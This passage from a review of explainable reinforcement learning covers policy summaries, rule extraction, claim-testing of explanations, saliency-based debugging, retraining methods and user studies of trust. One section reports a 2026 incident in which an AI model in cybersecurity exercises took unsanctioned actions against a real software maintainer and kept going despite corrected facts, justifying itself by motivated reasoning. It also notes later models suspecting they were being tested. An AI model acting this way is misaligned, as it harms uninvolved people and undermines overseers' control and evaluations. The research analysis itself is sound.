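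The user study had 200 participants, 192 of whom remained after exclusions. Participants watched an agent for two minutes, then rated a written summary and a set of clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The written summary scored higher on all eight measures, including clarity and usefulness, and 75.5% of participants preferred it. They then saw one type of summary and tried to pick the matching agent from three short videos. They did better than chance with either type, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two for any of the three agents, though for one agent, readers of the written summary were more confident.

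Some of the comments suggest why people preferred the text. One participant had seen the agent turn at seemingly random corners and wrote, "The summary explains why." The log contains only observations, actions and rewards, so the language model must have inferred any reason it gave. Sometimes the inference is safe. One agent could see only a 3-by-3 area, and its summary correctly described it as reacting to nearby objects. But a summary of the invented car's log would probably describe the car as braking reliably for obstacles, and every episode would support this, including those of the lamp policy.

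### Text that converts back into rules

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, use the language model only to interpret the question. If a user asks when the policy will tilt a mobile-phone antenna upwards, the model turns this into a database query that finds every logged step with that action. Ordinary software does the rest:

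1. Convert each number to a level, such as low, medium or high.
2. Group similar states together.
3. Within each group, keep the most common states, up to 70% of the total.
4. List the features that have the same level in all of them.
5. Insert these into a template, such as "interference is low AND signal strength is high", and join the groups with "OR".

The researchers also tried three language models for the writing, but the models left out information and misrepresented some of the data.

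The advantage of this rigid text is that software can convert it back into rules and measure how well they work. When a state fits conditions for several actions, the rules choose the action that the policy took most often under those conditions. When it fits none, they use the nearest condition. Terra and colleagues score four things:

- coverage, the share of logged states that fit at least one condition;
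- duplication, the number of conditions listed for more than one action;
- fidelity, how often the rules choose the policy's logged action;
- reward, how well the rules perform when they control the agent.

The older algorithm by Hayes and Shah produced no explanations for two of the four tasks, because every combination of high and low values occurred in the log. Keeping only common states solved this problem.

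The rules worked best on the hill-climbing car task, where they matched about 94% of the policy's logged actions after some tuning and completed the task in some episodes. On the pole-balancing task, they matched 73% of actions on average across several settings but earned only 17% of the highest reward, because a few wrong moves at critical moments were enough to drop the pole.

The antenna results show why one score is not enough:

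| Controller | Match with the policy's actions | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | – | 0.554 |
| Rules with two levels per feature | 70% | 0.544 |
| Rules with six levels per feature | 80% | 0.505 |

An operator who wants to replace the policy might choose the two-level rules. The six-level rules are better for understanding it, although even they disagree with the policy on a fifth of the logged steps.

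The fidelity scores come from the same log as the explanations, so we can't use them to tell whether the hypothetical car brakes because of the obstacle or the lamp. The template would at least mention both, but a language model might leave out the lamp as irrelevant.

The system answers questions about when the policy takes an action or what it does under some condition. Other questions need other signals, such as a counterfactual to explain why the car didn't coast. TalkToAgent, a 2025 system that Belouadah and colleagues describe in their review of related work, uses several cooperating language models to choose explanation tools that suit the user's question. Choosing the right tool avoids irrelevant answers, but its output can still be wrong.

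### Explaining a crash

A language model that recognises a well-known task may recall standard explanations instead of reading the log. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (2026) by disguising the task. They had GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 explain each of 91 failures, 47 from Frozen Lake (a grid game with holes in the ice) and 44 from Lunar Lander (the spacecraft task). To disguise Lunar Lander, they removed its name from the prompt and reversed the order of the numbers describing the state.

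GPT-5 scored the explanations on six measures, including correctness, relevance and conciseness. With the task disguised, overall scores held steady or rose slightly for all three models. But correctness fell for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2, while their explanations became more concise and followed instructions better. DeepSeek-R1 improved on every measure. The overall score can therefore hold steady while accuracy falls, because most of the measures concern how useful or well written the explanation is.

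The researchers suggest that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 had relied on memorised knowledge of the task. That is plausible, but the disguise also removed useful context. Someone who knows that the numbers describe a spacecraft can explain a crash better than someone who doesn't, even if both read the log carefully. A model may also have recognised the task despite the disguise. A better test would keep the task's familiar name but change how it works, so that recalled explanations would be wrong.

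The scoring has weaknesses too. GPT-5 judged its own explanations and its competitors', and it ranked first on most measures. One of the researchers read all the judged explanations and found the scores mostly reliable, though the judge was too generous to very short answers. With only one human rater, the check can't show how much another person would have agreed with that assessment.

Explaining a failed episode is different from explaining the policy. In one logged crash, the lander hit the ground tilted at about 118 degrees with its main engine firing. Past 90 degrees the engine pushes the craft downwards, which largely explains the crash but not why the policy fired the engine. In Frozen Lake, the agent sometimes slips sideways, so it can fall into a hole after a sensible move. The researchers say that the quality of the policies is mostly irrelevant to their study. An account of a crash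 helps an engineer decide where to look, but the engineer still has to query the policy to find out why it acted as it did.

### Testing each claim before the user reads it

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, add those queries to the writing process. Their system, FAX, has access to four tools: SHAP scores, a text summary of the episode's five most important moments as ranked by HIGHLIGHTS, a counterfactual search, and an editor that changes the policy's input and returns its new action. A language model chooses tools, reads their output and drafts an answer. It then checks the draft:

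1. Split the draft into separate claims about the policy.
2. Note whether each claim rests on a query to the policy, on a noisier signal such as SHAP, or on the language model's own knowledge.
3. For each doubtful claim, plan up to three tests, choosing edits for which the claim predicts a particular result.
4. Run the policy on the edited inputs and mark the claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.
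5. Rewrite the answer, removing or correcting refuted claims and either leaving out inconclusive ones or stating them with caution.

Suppose a draft explanation is that the policy made a stone pickaxe to get iron. The language model can remove everything related to iron from the input and run the policy again. If the policy still makes the pickaxe, the claim fails.

Kim and colleagues tested FAX in Crafter, a game where an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. They trained three policies with different rewards, so that one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking. General knowledge of the game doesn't help much in predicting how these policies differ, and two of them can take the same action in the same state for different reasons. The test used 41 scenarios, each combining a policy, a state and a question. Ten questions were about why the policy did something,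 11 about what it would do if something changed, 10 about when it would take a certain action, and 10 about its plans.

Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, wrote the explanations and helped score them. The table gives averages over three runs, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Method | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the tools, without a language model | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
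| Language model free to use the tools | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Planned use of tools, then a draft | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, with self-reflection and a rewrite | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Fluency is almost useless for judging faithfulness here. The language model alone wrote almost flawlessly but had the lowest faithfulness score. Neither giving it access to the tools nor asking it to reflect on its draft helped much.

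The comparison with self-reflection helps show whether testing improved FAX's explanations, since rewriting the drafts might have improved them on its own. Both methods started from the same drafts and were scored together. FAX scored 0.40 and self-reflection 0.18, with FAX ahead in 34 of the 41 scenarios. The researchers did not test a system that makes the same number of extra queries without aiming them at particular claims, so some of the gain may come simply from having more information about the policy.

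Testing explanations uses more tokens (pieces of text). FAX used about 38,700 per question, compared with 14,900 for the version that stopped at the draft.

### What a score of 0.46 means

An evaluating language model reads each explanation and writes five predictions. Each prediction consists of a claim from the explanation, an edit to the original state and the exact action the policy should then take. The software makes the edit and runs the policy. The explanation's faithfulness score is the share of its predictions that come true. Across the 41 scenarios, 46% of the predictions based on FAX's explanations came true.

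The score depends on how many predictions the evaluator bases on each statement, so it can differ from the share of statements that are true. Suppose an explanation of the lamp policy claims correctly that the car brakes when the lamp is lit, and incorrectly that it brakes for obstacles. If the evaluator bases four correct predictions on the first claim and one wrong prediction on the second, the score is 0.8. If the evaluator instead bases one correct prediction on the first and four wrong predictions on the second, the score is 0.2, even though half the claims are true in both cases.

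A true statement can also lead to a wrong prediction. Told correctly that a policy is heading for a tree, the evaluator might predict a step to the left when the policy goes up first and then left. Scores also depend on the evaluator's ability. With a smaller evaluator, Qwen3-8B, FAX's score fell to 0.28, though it was still the highest. Even with the larger evaluator, FAX scored only 0.46 in the main evaluation and 0.40 in the comparison with self-reflection.

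Scores are also hard to compare across tasks. The researchers ran a second set of tests on models that classify people from tables of data, for example by their risk of diabetes. Predictions only had to give the direction in which the model's output would move, so a random explanation would score about 0.5. The plain language model scored 0.74 and FAX 0.70. The plain model had no tools and no description of the data, but it could guess what a sensible classifier would do. When the researchers retrained the classifiers without their most important feature, the plain model's score fell, while FAX's stayed at about 0.7.

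The scoring method may favour FAX in Crafter. Each explanation is scored on its own set of predictions, so one that describes a few simple, tested behaviours may score well more easily than one that describes a broad strategy. FAX can also report the result of an edit it has already tried, and the evaluator may then propose the same edit. Kim and colleagues reduced the credit for copied edits in the tests on tables, but not in Crafter. They suggest also testing all explanations on a fixed set of states. No people took part in the evaluation, so it is unknown whether FAX's explanations would help users predict the policies' behaviour.

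FAX's editor changes the policy's input rather than the game, so some edits may create impossible situations. The results of those edits are evidence that the policy responds to a feature, but not that it relies on it. FAX can also reject a true claim about a car that brakes for either the obstacle or the lamp, because removing the obstacle alone changes nothing while the lamp is lit. Three tests are enough to avoid this mistake if the language model uses them to remove the obstacle alone, the lamp alone, and both together.

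## Using explanations to find and fix faults

Developers often want an explanation so that they can repair a policy. This gives them a further way to check a claim about what the policy relies on: if the claim is right, it should suggest a change to the training that makes the failure rarer. A sound debugging procedure has six steps:

1. Describe the failure so that someone else could count it, for example "hits a stationary obstacle in 12 of 200 test drives".
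2. List the causes that could produce it. The usual ones are the reward, the observation, exploration (what the agent tried during training) and memory.
3. Choose a signal that would differ depending on the cause.
4. Change the suspected cause in the environment, leave the policy alone, and see whether the failure rate changes.
5. Change the training. Train a second copy for just as long without the change.
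6. Compare the two copies on states that played no part in the diagnosis.

For the invented car, the second and third steps might produce this table:

| Suspected cause | Evidence for it | Change to the training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward: a crash costs too little | Forcing the car to brake earns no more reward than letting it crash | Raise the penalty |
| Observation: the car responds to the lamp, not the obstacle | It stops for the same obstacle once the developer lights the lamp | Vary the lamp and the obstacle separately |
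| Exploration: the agent rarely braked in such states | The training logs contain few examples | Start more episodes there |
| Memory: the obstacle has passed out of view | The car acts the same whether or not earlier images showed the obstacle | Include more hidden obstacles |

The test for the reward forces the car to take each action in the simulator and shows which one earns more reward. It doesn't rely on the car's Q-values because they would be misleading if the car had never learned to avoid obstacles.

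An agent's use of memory is harder to examine. Greydanus and colleagues shrank the numbers in their agents' memory by 1% and measured how much the output changed. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They warned that any disturbance might matter most at that moment, so the result may not be specific to memory. Changing the earlier images while keeping the latest one fixed tests memory more directly and requires only queries to the policy.

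The last step needs enough trials. The hypothetical car crashes in 6% of drives. If a repair had no effect, the car would still have a 29% chance of completing 20 fresh drives without a crash, and about a 4.5% chance of completing 50.

### The planted hints

In the best-known demonstration that saliency can expose a fault, Greydanus and colleagues (2018) added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The pixels encoded the action an expert agent was most likely to take. One set of agents learned to copy the expert from these frames. Control agents learned the same task with random values in the hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself.

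After three million frames of training, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two sets apart by watching them play. Saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games, because the outputs of the agents with real hints responded strongly to the hint pixels.

This was a fair test of the method because the researchers knew the right answer in advance, but it was also an easy one. The hints had no role in the game, so a bright spot on them immediately looked suspicious. A bright spot on the invented car's lamp would be easier to excuse, because it is sensible for a car to respond to a warning lamp. The agents had also learned by imitation rather than from reward, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary reinforcement learning produces such shortcuts.

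The researchers then surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, answered questions, and then watched the same videos with saliency maps added. The table shows which agent the students thought had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Plain videos | Videos with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
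| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who answered correctly rose from 11 to 18. With saliency, 21 students said that the faulty agent mainly used the hint pixels, and several wrote that they had changed their minds because of "the green dots".

The main weakness is that everyone saw the plain videos first. Some students might have changed their answers after any second viewing, or because being asked again made them think their first answer was wrong. A separate group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how large this effect was. The survey also covered only one pair of agents, and 13 of the 31 students still did not pick the sound agent after seeing the maps.

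### Ms. Pac-Man and the missing penalty

Greydanus and colleagues also used saliency on agents that had failed to learn a game well. In Ms. Pac-Man, the outputs of several partly trained agents responded to the corridors, which change appearance as Pac-Man eats the dots, but not to the ghosts or Pac-Man. This led the researchers to examine the reward, and they found that an agent received zero reward, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught it. They suggested that this reward was too sparse for the agent to learn that ghosts are dangerous.

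The researchers did not test this diagnosis by adding a penalty and retraining the agents, so it is still a hypothesis. It is reasonable but open to doubt, because a caught Pac-Man loses a life and some chance of eating more dots, which can lower the return even without an explicit penalty. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, a dot eaten 100 steps later still counts for 37% of its value. However, the game soon resumes if Pac-Man has lives left, so the loss may be too small to learn from.

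Forcing actions could help settle this. Starting from frames with a ghost nearby, a developer could steer Pac-Man to safety in one copy of the game, let the ghost catch it in another, and compare the discounted rewards. If escaping earned clearly more, the reward would already discourage being caught, and poor exploration would become the more likely cause. As a final test, the developer could train new agents with and without a penalty for being caught and count how often ghosts catch them.

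The maps showed similar patterns in two other games. In Frostbite, they highlighted the goal at the top of the screen when the agent needed to jump to a nearby platform. In the racing game Enduro, they highlighted distant mountains instead of the car ahead. In these games too, the researchers identified a distraction but did not test a fix.

### Repairs with measured results

Better evidence comes from work that retrains the policy. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, start from a policy that has stopped improving and use an explanation to decide where it should practise. Their method is as follows:

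1. Train a simplified version of StateMask, the network that finds steps at which random actions would change the final reward.
2. Run the policy for an episode and pick the most important state.
3. Start some of the new training episodes from such states and the rest from the usual starting point.
4. Give the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

The training reward is then

R′ = R + λ(f(s′) − f̂(s′))²

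where R is the normal reward, s′ is the next state and λ sets the size of the bonus. The function f is a fixed random network, and f̂ is a second network that learns to predict its output. The prediction error is large in states the agent has rarely visited and shrinks as they become familiar.

RICE improved the policy in all eight tasks in the main comparison. To find out how much the explanation contributed, Cheng and colleagues ran the same procedure with randomly chosen states instead of the important ones. They also tried continuing the ordinary training. Higher rewards are better, including where they are negative.

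| Task | Before | More ordinary training | Random states | Important states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walking robot | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reaching arm | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| Running robot | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
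| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Evading a malware detector (%) | 42.2 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 57.5 |

In the four robot tasks, the explanation made little difference. Random states achieved 86% to 94% of the gain, and more ordinary training did about as well. In the other four tasks, random states achieved at most 42% of the gain, and in network defence they made the policy worse. The malware result is less certain because the standard deviations were about as large as the nine-point gap between random and important states.

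These are good results for importance scores, but the comparison does not count the simulator time used to train the mask network. Choosing states at random does not require this time, so a stricter test would give it to the random version for additional training.

A repair can also make a policy worse. The original StateMask work restarted training only from important states. When Cheng and colleagues repeated this, the driving score fell from 10.3 to 7.6 and the network defence score from −23.6 to −27.0. They blame overfitting to the chosen states. In RICE, starting a quarter or half of the episodes from important states worked best.

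RICE identifies where a policy should practise, but not why it fails. If the reward for the invented car penalised crashing less than braking, more practice near obstacles would only make the car better at earning that reward. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state and a policy that already reaches most of the useful states. Restarting from an important state teaches the policy little if it already takes the best action there.

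Later work also uses explanations to change the actions or the reward. *UTILITY* (Liu and Zhu, 2025) uses a two-level explanation of an agent's mistakes. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the higher level helps reshape the reward, while the lower level constrains the retraining. The survey also describes a 2021 method that finds the crucial steps in lost episodes and corrects them with a lookup table. Its success depends heavily on the size of the table and on how much random exploration the developer can do.

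Tan, Yan and Yang (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model to diagnose the agent's faults. Software turns the logs into text, and the language model marks the critical states, suggests better actions for them and scores the agent's choices there. The agent then retrains with the suggested actions, the scores or both. In Pong, for example, one diagnosis was that the agent's racket was too far to the left at step 150 to reach the ball. Tan and colleagues report larger improvements than earlier methods achieved in Pong and in simulated robot tasks.

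A higher score would show that the language model gave good advice, but not that it correctly explained the old policy. Anyone who knows Pong can say where the racket should have been without knowing why the policy put it elsewhere. The prompt for Pong also told the language model where an episode ends and which kinds of state to treat as critical, so part of the diagnosis came from the researchers.

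### Cheaper ways to find a fault

Before computing explanations, a developer could run the policy more often. This finds failures but does not identify their causes, and rare failures take many runs to find. If a policy fails in one episode out of 100, a developer needs to run 299 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Targeted tests can take much less computation than saliency maps when the developer already suspects a particular input. Playing three episodes with random hints would take 6,000 runs of the network, whereas Greydanus and colleagues needed about 1.5 million to map three episodes of the same length. If the score collapsed, the developer would have direct evidence that the agent relied on the hints, which the maps alone could not provide. A developer who did not suspect the hints could divide the screen into 16 blocks and scramble each in turn for three episodes.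 This would take 96,000 runs, but scrambling part of the playing field would also disrupt a sound agent.

Researchers could test whether explanations help developers fix faults by planting known faults in several policies and giving two groups of developers the same number of hours to repair them. One group would have explanations, and the other would have only videos, logs and the simulator. The researchers would then compare how often each group's repaired policies fail on fresh states.

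Very few such comparisons exist. RICE comes closest, but it compares ways of retraining a policy, not ways of finding its faults. Gajcin and colleagues list debugging among the reasons developers need explanations, but they evaluated their counterfactuals on qualities such as plausibility and speed and did not use them to repair the bicycle policy. *Explain to Gain* (Quintana-Amate, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) also describes using explanations to guide training as under-explored. There is currently little evidence that explanations help developers fix policies faster than ordinary testing does.

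### Replaying an incident with altered facts

Investigators can use the same procedure on language-model agents by editing the facts in the agent's text instead of a game state. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran cybersecurity exercises with Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model was supposed to act only within a simulated network, but internet access was on and the usual safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

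In the most serious run, the model targeted a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise. It had described the people involved as "personas", so it may have mistaken a real person for part of the simulation. Another possible cause is that it would have pursued the task even if it had known the maintainer was real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, separated these causes by replaying the run from just before a key action. Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary. They first removed misleading words such as "persona", then added between 0 and 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification. A simulator without internet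 access supplied the results of the model's actions. In separate copies, they asked the model whether continuing would be in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

After about four clarifications, the model more often than not said that continuing would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued in all 25 replays. Also adding a section that explicitly told it not to continue reduced this to three of 25.

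Correcting the facts was therefore not enough to stop the model, but a direct prohibition usually was. This is strong evidence that the model was not simply mistaken about the facts, but it does not show that the model knowingly targeted a real person. During the task, the model often either reasoned that the maintainer was simulated or did not consider harm at all. Its reasons were often poor. For example, when asked whether the maintainer was real, it often treated a file written for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

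Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured completing the task. They say their evidence about the training is indirect because they had no access to its details. Several other models continued after saying that a real person would be harmed, but for some of them the gap nearly disappeared when the question was instead whether the maintainer was real.

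The researchers also measured the behaviour in 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 reached the most serious stage in 60% of runs, the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5, another later Anthropic model, in none. However, the later models suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations that the models did not take for tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also never reached the most serious stage, but its written reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where those obstacles are absent.

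### Signs that a debugging story is wrong

A convincing account of a failure can survive for a long time if nobody looks for evidence against it. Several results should make a developer doubt the diagnosis:

- The explanation fits the successes equally well. If the ghosts have low saliency even in episodes where Pac-Man keeps escaping from them, low saliency does not explain why other episodes end badly.
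- The failure continues after the suspected cause has gone, as it did when the institute corrected the facts in its replays.
- An arbitrary change works almost as well. For the walking robot, restarting from random states achieved 94% of RICE's gain, so the particular states chosen can explain little of the improvement.
- The signal improves but the behaviour does not. In the experiment by Beylier and colleagues with moving buttons, the retrained agents had more saliency on the buttons but could barely do the task.
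- The fault is older than its supposed cause. Elashkin and Grumberg compared taxi policies from three stages of training, and a developer can examine saved copies in the same way. If the invented car was already hitting obstacles before it began to respond to the lamp, the lamp did not start the problem.
- The repair works only on the episodes that the developer studied, or only for one random seed.
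- The failure disappears because the policy now does less. A car that never leaves the kerb has no collisions, so the developer should also check how many journeys it completes.

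## Measuring what users understand and whether trust is appropriate

A developer who doubts a self-driving car's policy can retrain it, but a passenger can only decide when to let it drive. An explanation is useful to the passenger if it improves that decision. Many user studies measure something easier, such as whether people liked the explanation, and report the result as trust or understanding.

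### Five outcomes

The table gives one task for each of five outcomes, using the invented car.

| Outcome | Task | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rate the explanation's clarity and usefulness from 1 to 5 | Whether the explanation is true |
| Stated trust | Rate your trust in the car from 1 to 5 | Whether the car deserves it |
| Predicting the next action | Look at a new road scene and say whether the car will brake | Whether you would let it drive there |
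| Picking the better agent | Compare two cars and choose one to drive you, with a bonus for choosing the safer one | Where the safer car will fail |
| Relying on the agent only where it is reliable | In each of many scenes, let the car drive or take over, with pay that depends on the result | Whether you would do as well in other kinds of scene |

Only the last task measures appropriate trust as defined at the start. Some researchers also ask people to describe an agent's strategy, which tests understanding more broadly but requires someone to grade the answers.

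Studies often measure something other than the outcome they name. *ReShap* and *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) both include a "trust calibration" task, in which people watch clips of a policy and of its readable surrogate and rate their trust in each on a five-point scale. A rating alone cannot show whether people's trust matches the agent's reliability. In the other task in both papers, people read the surrogate and work out what the agent will do. A correct answer shows that someone can follow the surrogate's rules, but those rules predict the original policy only where the two agree.

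In the user study for *CausalXRL* (2026), participants gave an average rating of 4.00 to a statement that they felt able to anticipate the agents' next moves. This rating measures their confidence in their predictions, not how accurate those predictions were.

### Selected moments and saliency maps

In their 2021 Pac-Man study, Huber, Weitz and colleagues measured satisfaction, understanding and choice between agents in the same people. They trained three agents for five million steps each:

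- The regular agent learned from the ordinary game score.
- The power pill agent received a reward only for eating power pills, which let Pac-Man eat ghosts for a short time.
- The fear-ghosts agent learned from the game score but also lost 100 points of reward whenever a ghost caught it.

Each participant saw one of four kinds of video summary. Every summary showed five moments of play, with the ten states before and after each. In two conditions, the moments were a random sample from recorded games, so common situations were more likely to appear. In the other two, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selected them. The researchers changed its importance formula to the gap between the best and second-best Q-values, because some agents largely ignored some of the nine possible actions, which made the lowest Q-values unreliable. One random condition and one HIGHLIGHTS-DIV condition also had a saliency map, made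 by relevance propagation and shown as green highlighting.

The 133 participants, recruited online, first played the game and had to pass quizzes about the rules and the videos. They received $4 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. In the first task, they described each agent's strategy and picked up to three objects that mattered most to it. The researchers had decided in advance how to score the objects. For the power pill agent, for example, choosing power pills or Pac-Man earned a point, and anything else lost one. In the second task, participants compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play for them. The videos hid the score, and the correct choice was the agent with the higher average score over 10,000 recorded steps.

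| Summary | People | Object score, total for three agents | Correct choices between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 33 | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments with saliency | 34 | 0.73 | 65% |
| Selected moments | 33 | 2.50 | 70% |
| Selected moments with saliency | 33 | 2.55 | 71% |

The analysis left out people who had not watched enough of the videos, five in the first task and 11 in the second.

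Selected moments improved the object scores both without saliency (p = 0.008) and with it (p = 0.00003). They also improved choices between agents without saliency (p = 0.014), but not significantly with it (p = 0.18). People were more satisfied with selected moments in the first task (without saliency, 3.63 versus 3.17 out of 5), but not significantly so in the second.

Saliency maps did not significantly improve any of these results. They may have helped people choose between agents after seeing random moments (p = 0.062) and describe the agents' strategies after seeing selected moments (p = 0.088). People's descriptions suggest that the maps helped them notice that the agents used information from the area around Pac-Man.

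The saliency maps may also have done harm. Among people who saw random moments, those who also saw the maps had about half the object score of those who didn't. The researchers tested only for improvement and got a p-value of 0.965, so a test for harm would have given about 0.04. This result could be due to chance because it is one of several comparisons, but it is worth following up.

Most participants did not mention the maps when they justified their answers. Huber and colleagues suggest that highlighting is hard to follow in a moving video and that people did not know what to infer from it. One participant was unsure whether to prefer an AI that "'looked' around more at the board" or one that focused on a small area. Another possible reason is that the maps differ little from one action to another. The study is therefore weak evidence about saliency maps made in other ways.

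The researchers treat the choice between agents as a measure of appropriate trust. This choice shows whether people prefer the agent that scores higher, but not whether they know when that agent will fail. Even when shown selected moments, people chose the wrong agent about 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Reward bars

Reward decomposition explains an action by showing which kinds of reward the agent expects from it. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each kind of reward c, and the ordinary Q-value is their sum:

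Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Suppose the invented car predicts a reward of 4 for safety and −1 for speed if it brakes, and 1 for each if it coasts. The totals are 3 and 2, so it brakes. A bar chart of the four numbers shows that safety outweighed the loss of speed. The owner can share this chart without sharing the model's weights, but can't produce it for an ordinary finished policy, because the agent has to learn to predict each reward separately from the start of training.

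Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars and saliency maps on 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects each turn. Participants predicted its choice at 14 turns. After each prediction, they saw what the agent did, along with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers graded their descriptions.

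People who saw both reward bars and saliency described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Those who saw reward bars, with or without saliency, did better than those who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency was inconclusive (p = 0.086). The bars also revealed a fault. The agent expected large penalties for damaging its own side, even for many actions that attacked enemies, because it had sometimes hit allies at random during training. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars.

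The prediction results were less favourable, and showed that people who can describe an agent well may still fail to predict it. Accuracy varied greatly from turn to turn, and no group improved during the session. At three turns, people with both explanations were the least accurate and people with neither were the most accurate. Those with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. Some tried to consider everything they had seen, while people without explanations used simple rules such as "it attacks the weakest enemy".

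In an earlier experiment by Iyer and colleagues, people also predicted a Pac-Man agent's behaviour equally well from object saliency maps and from plain screenshots.

Prediction scores also depend on the number of possible actions. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) reanalyses Anderson and colleagues' data alongside data from a task with 144 possible actions. Guessing is right 25% of the time with four actions and 0.7% with 144. When only exact matches count, a nearly correct prediction among 144 actions scores the same as one that is far off.

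In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) combined reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS. They ran one study with four highway-driving agents and another with three Pac-Man agents. The agents had learned different priorities. One driving agent earned a reward of 8 for keeping to the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up, while another earned 1, 5 and 8 for the same actions. Participants saw either important or frequently visited states, with or without reward bars, and had to identify each agent's priorities.

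Reward bars helped in both studies and had a larger effect than HIGHLIGHTS, which helped only with Pac-Man. Combining the two helped most when an agent's priorities were close together. The task suited the bars because they display the priorities that participants had to name. The bars can also show a large expected reward for safety in a car that fails to respond to a pedestrian. People with reward bars saw still images while people without them saw short videos, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bars.

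### Judging whether an update helped

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied users' repeated decisions about whether to accept a new version of a learning agent. The agent collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. In each of five rounds, a participant corrected the agent's moves, and the software proposed whichever of several trained policies best matched the corrections. The analysis covered 280 people in four groups. For one group, the software adopted the new policy automatically and only notified participants that the agent had changed. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side before accepting or rejecting the update. Depending on the group, they saw the policies on the board they had just corrected, a random board, or the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

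The researchers judged each choice by the policies' average scores over 18 boards. When an update had made the agent worse, people who saw the high-contrast board made the right choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the demonstrations. Similarly, people have preferred written summaries of a policy to clips, though they did not identify agents more accurately from the summaries.

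Results for harmful updates should be reported separately because most updates helped. In the group with automatic updates, 65% of updates improved the average score, so someone who accepted every update without looking would have been right about 65% of the time but would never have rejected a harmful one.

At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a round for a bonus. In the high-contrast group, people who let the agent play had significantly better agents than people who did not (p = 0.006). The other groups showed no such difference. This is good evidence that the demonstrations helped people match their reliance to the agent's quality, although each person made only one decision.

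However, the software found the high-contrast board by scoring both policies with the same reward that the researchers used to judge the choices. It could simply tell the user which policy scores better on average. The method would be more useful if it also worked when nobody had written down the user's preferences as a reward.

Users can also ask for the behaviour they want to see. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) finds clips that match a description, such as a car that starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle and ends in lane 4. People with some knowledge of AI were better at finding faulty behaviour with it than with a fixed summary, and they used it to test and reject their own theories about the agent. The clips come from a library of recorded play, so users can't ask about states the agent has never visited.

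*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found another gap between performance and ratings. In a study of 20 people, a new kind of summary helped participants answer questions about how several agents coordinated, but they rated it only slightly higher than the older flowcharts.

### Taking control

Deciding when to take over from an agent is closer to what a driver has to do. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing people the states in which a policy's choice of action matters most. They define a state as critical if

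maxₐ Q(s, a) − meanₐ Q(s, a) > t

where t is a threshold. This is the gap between the best and average actions, one of the alternatives to the original HIGHLIGHTS formula.

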